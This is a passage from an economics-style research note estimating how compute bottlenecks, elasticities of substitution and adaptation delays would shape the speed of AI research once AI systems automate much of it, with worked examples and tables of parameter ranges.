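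The two sides also disagree about what the scarce input is. Davidson argues that researchers need experiments, and that a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips if its algorithms become twice as efficient. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that efficiency gains don't increase their number because the largest models get bigger too. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

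That history is strong evidence against a σ close to zero, which would have made the slowdown unavoidable. It is weaker evidence for a σ of one or more, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and could have made up for some of the missing experiments. Davidson settles on the equivalent of a σ between 0.83 and 1, and calls the article a rough research note. At a σ of 0.83, the ceiling is 32 times the original speed, so the bottleneck would appear much later than Epoch AI expects.

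*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They think that whether compute becomes a bottleneck depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody has the data to settle this.

### The missing delay

None of these models includes a delay before research methods adapt. The production function describes how compute and labour combine at one moment. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve over time, but the way researchers combine compute and labour stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves a full account of the roles of compute to future research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does the same for directed technical change.

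Davidson comes closest to describing a delay. The article discusses the economist Charles Jones's hypothesis that σ is low in the short run because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. In ordinary industries this takes years or decades. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in "days or weeks", but gives no measurements to support this.

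A modeller can add the delay by replacing K with BK, where B is the number of experiments the same chips can run compared with before the shock. If methods eventually raise B to B*, and half of the adjustment takes m months, then after t months

ln B = (1 − 2^(−t/m)) × ln B*

This is the geometric lag in continuous form. If B* is 2 and m is 6, the laboratory can run 41 percent more experiments after six months and 68 percent more after a year. In the earlier example with ten times the labour and a σ of 0.7, doubling B raises research effort from 2.4 to 3.9 times its original level, so better methods raise the maximum speed of research as well as its current speed.

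### How much effort would shift

Suppose the relative price of experiment compute rises tenfold. If the share of research effort spent on saving compute responds with an elasticity of 0.354, as Popp estimated for US energy patents after the oil shocks, that share would grow by a factor of 10^0.354, or about 2.3. A laboratory that had spent 10 percent of its effort on saving compute would then spend 23 percent.

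| Rise in relative price | Elasticity of 0.2 | Elasticity of 0.354 | Elasticity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.5 times | 5.1 times | 40 times |

*The lowest elasticity is close to the estimates for fuel-saving car patents, and the highest is the rough figure for cotton machinery.*

The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the data. Even crude oil only quadrupled in price in 1973, and the overall energy prices in Popp's study rose less. The formula must also fail at some point, since a laboratory that already devotes half its effort to saving compute cannot multiply that share by 2.3.

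The elasticity applies to the share of research effort spent on saving compute, but in AI research the total effort could change too. If the relative price of compute rises tenfold because the laboratory has ten times as much research labour, the labour spent on saving compute grows about 23-fold. The oil shocks brought no such increase in the number of inventors.

More effort may also not save proportionally more compute. Suppose that ordinary progress lets the same chips run 1.5 times as many experiments each year. If this rate of progress rose in proportion to effort, 2.3 times the effort would bring a 2.5-fold gain in a year, and 23 times the effort would bring a gain of more than 9,000-fold. The second figure isn't credible, because ideas overlap, the best ones come first, and someone has to test them.

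The assumed 1.5-fold gain is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result, including 3-fold a year for the initial training of models and 10-fold for their whole development. Gundlach and colleagues found 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Since most experiments are much smaller than the final model, 1.5 to 2.5 is a better starting range for them than 3 or 10. A modeller should also subtract this autonomous improvement, which would happen without a shortage, before attributing any gain to one.

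### How long the shift would take

AI laboratories can mostly skip replacing equipment, which was one of the delays in the earlier cases. Suppose a new compute-saving method takes 12 months to come into use: 3 months for managers to decide that the work is worthwhile, 6 months of research labour, and 3 months of tests whose length depends on the available compute. If AI systems do the labour ten times as fast, it takes 0.6 months and the total falls to 6.6 months.

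The 3–6–3 split is an assumption, with no measurements behind it. The table varies it while keeping the original total at 12 months.

| Deciding | Research labour | Compute-bound tests | Total with labour 10 times as fast | Total if deciding is also 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6.6 months | 3.9 months |
| 1 month | 10 months | 1 month | 3.0 months | 2.1 months |
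| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 9.3 months | 3.9 months |

Even if labour took no time, the total in the first row would still be 6 months. The test stage could also become longer than before, because AI researchers who propose ten times as many ideas create a longer queue for the same chips. If the tests in the first row take 6 months instead of 3, the total is 9.6 months.

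The example assumes faster labour, not more of it. Ten AI systems can try ten ideas at once, but steps that each depend on the previous result must still be done in order. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, limits on parallel work could delay an acceleration even after AI systems have taken over all research and development.

If a method has to be tested in a full-size model, three months is a reasonable guess for the tests, because Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take that long or longer. Some improvements avoid this wait because developers can add them to a model they have already trained. For the rest, the only evidence from a real laboratory is DeepSeek's adaptation of its training software to restricted chips, which took up to about two years from the first US controls.

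### Tests that use the scarce input

Researchers looking for ways to run AI experiments with less compute usually have to run experiments to find them, which uses the same scarce chips. An engineer inventing a better solar heater in 1974, by contrast, needed very little oil.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of experiment compute a month, and a new method takes 15 units to test and then saves 10 units a month. After a month and a half, the method has saved as much compute as its tests used. If only one such idea in five works, the laboratory uses 75 units on tests for each success and needs seven and a half months to save that much. By then it may have changed the models that the method was designed for.

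A higher shadow price does not shorten either period, because the tests use chip-hours and the savings are also measured in chip-hours. It only makes the project's labour cheaper relative to compute. A compute shortage should therefore most encourage work on ideas that take a lot of labour but little compute to test. Davidson's list of uses for abundant labour includes several of these, such as designing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. The shortage would do much less to encourage work on a new training method that needs a series of large trial runs. Elasticities from energy, where tests did not use up the expensive input, are probably too high for such methods.

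### Old lags and the pace of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Chan and colleagues note that this length has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. At that rate, it would double about 15 times over Popp's median lag of 3.7 years, a roughly 30,000-fold increase. The trend may not last that long, but even a few more doublings would change who does the research. A modeller who copied the lag from energy patents would be assuming that methods adapt only as fast as 1970s inventors did, while everything else moves at the speed of AI. The 6.6 months in the example would still cover a little over two doublings.

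Research labour is not yet ten times as abundant. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues give the figure for March as 1 percent. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. If the work that Claude now leads used to take up 26 percent of employees' time, the same employees could get about 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74).

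Other estimates of the gain are higher, but well below tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. It also cites Anthropic staff who put theirs at about 4 times, but considers that figure very likely too high. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times, partly because experiments also need compute. If research labour has doubled relative to compute and σ is 1, the relative price of compute has also doubled. At Popp's elasticity, this would raise the share of effort spent on saving compute by only 28 percent, which would be hard to notice in a field that changes so quickly.

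### Fast adaptation and its limits

AI research will probably respond faster than innovation did in any of the historical cases, because laboratories can put a new method into use by changing their code. Laboratories also record how much compute each run uses, although the records help only if individual researchers see them and have a reason to care.

AI systems already save compute when serving finished models. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the low-level code that runs on the company's chips, and that this and related improvements cut serving costs by 20 percent. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for the main one to check, and made text generation over 15 percent more efficient.

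Serving is an unusually favourable case, though, because engineers can measure at once whether new code gives the same answers with less compute. An experiment that uses less compute has to lead researchers to the same conclusion as one that uses more, and they may not find out whether it did until they have trained the full-size model.

Small tests can make a method look better or worse than it would at large scale. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. A laboratory that tested it only on small models would have underrated it. In an article for Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team concludes that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is compatible with Barnett's estimate that about half of the methods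 in two leading models could have been tested on eight chips, because a few large advances may have contributed more than many small ones. However, Chan and colleagues also note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small runs and may learn to make better ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with two formulas. If capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, better algorithms always help. If it is min(A, T) × T, they help only until A reaches T. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing unless T also rises.

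The same paper has a more hopeful explanation for why algorithms have improved most at large scale. Developers expected more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. Under a lasting shortage, they might instead look for methods suited to small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is Hicks's hypothesis applied to compute. Such methods would also be easier to test, because results from small runs would no longer have to predict the behaviour of much larger ones. This is still a conjecture, and it depends on developers expecting the shortage to last.

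Laboratories may also have made the easiest savings already, since their chips have been expensive for years. METR tested how well AI agents could save compute by speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked on. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, even though AI labour was abundant. The curve of the agents' progress against spending comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

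### How laboratories ration compute

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run AI coding systems internally grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, and OpenAI does not give its current level. Still, the company moved chips toward AI labour in that time, so reallocating compute can be much faster than inventing ways to save it.

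If chips can move freely between uses, the production function predicts a shift toward AI labour when σ is above one. But the same shift would occur at a low σ if earlier models had been too unreliable to be worth running, so the growth in coding use is weak evidence on substitution. It does show that AI labour now competes with experiments for chips inside the laboratory.

Laboratories can also respond to a shortage by buying more compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These developers could therefore expand faster than world supply by outbidding other users, which weakens their incentive to save compute. If their combined share becomes much larger, their growth will depend on chip production, and the shadow price of experiments could rise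 sharply even without new export controls.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish three measures, including compute allocation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers also said how they expected their answers to change after six months, the survey would give a first estimate of the delay.

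### Ranges for a model

These ranges are rough, and only the elasticities in the first two rows come from estimates that someone has made directly.

| Quantity | Range | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution before methods adapt | 0.7 to 1 | At 0.7, AI research is like manufacturing. At 1, extra labour always speeds up research. Whitfill and Wu's 2.58 is a useful optimistic test. |
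| Elasticity of the share of effort spent on saving compute | 0.2 to 0.8, with 0.35 in the middle | Researchers respond to the shadow price of compute as inventors did to the prices of energy and cotton. |
| Reduction in compute per experiment after a tenfold price rise, beyond ordinary progress | 5 to 60 percent | At 5 percent, the gain is as small as it was for Indian cotton. At 60 percent, researchers find one method as good as DeepSeek's sparse experts, and it works equally well for experiments. |
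| Delay for known methods | 0 to 3 months | The methods already exist, and small tests are enough. |
| Delay for new methods, with labour 10 times as fast | 3 to 9 months | The work would have taken 12 months, with one of the splits in the earlier table. |
| Delay for new methods without faster labour | 12 to 24 months | At 12 months, the illustrative example is right. At 24 months, adaptation takes as long as DeepSeek's did. |
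| Slowest case | 44 months for half of the response | AI research adapts no faster than US energy research did. |

The size of the saving matters at least as much as its timing. With ten times the labour, fixed compute and a σ of 0.7, research initially runs at 2.4 times its original speed. Cutting compute per experiment by 5 percent raises this to only 2.5 times, while a 40 percent cut raises it to 3.5 times and a 60 percent cut to 4.5 times. If the 40 percent cut arrives after nine months instead of three, the laboratory loses about six months of progress at its original speed.
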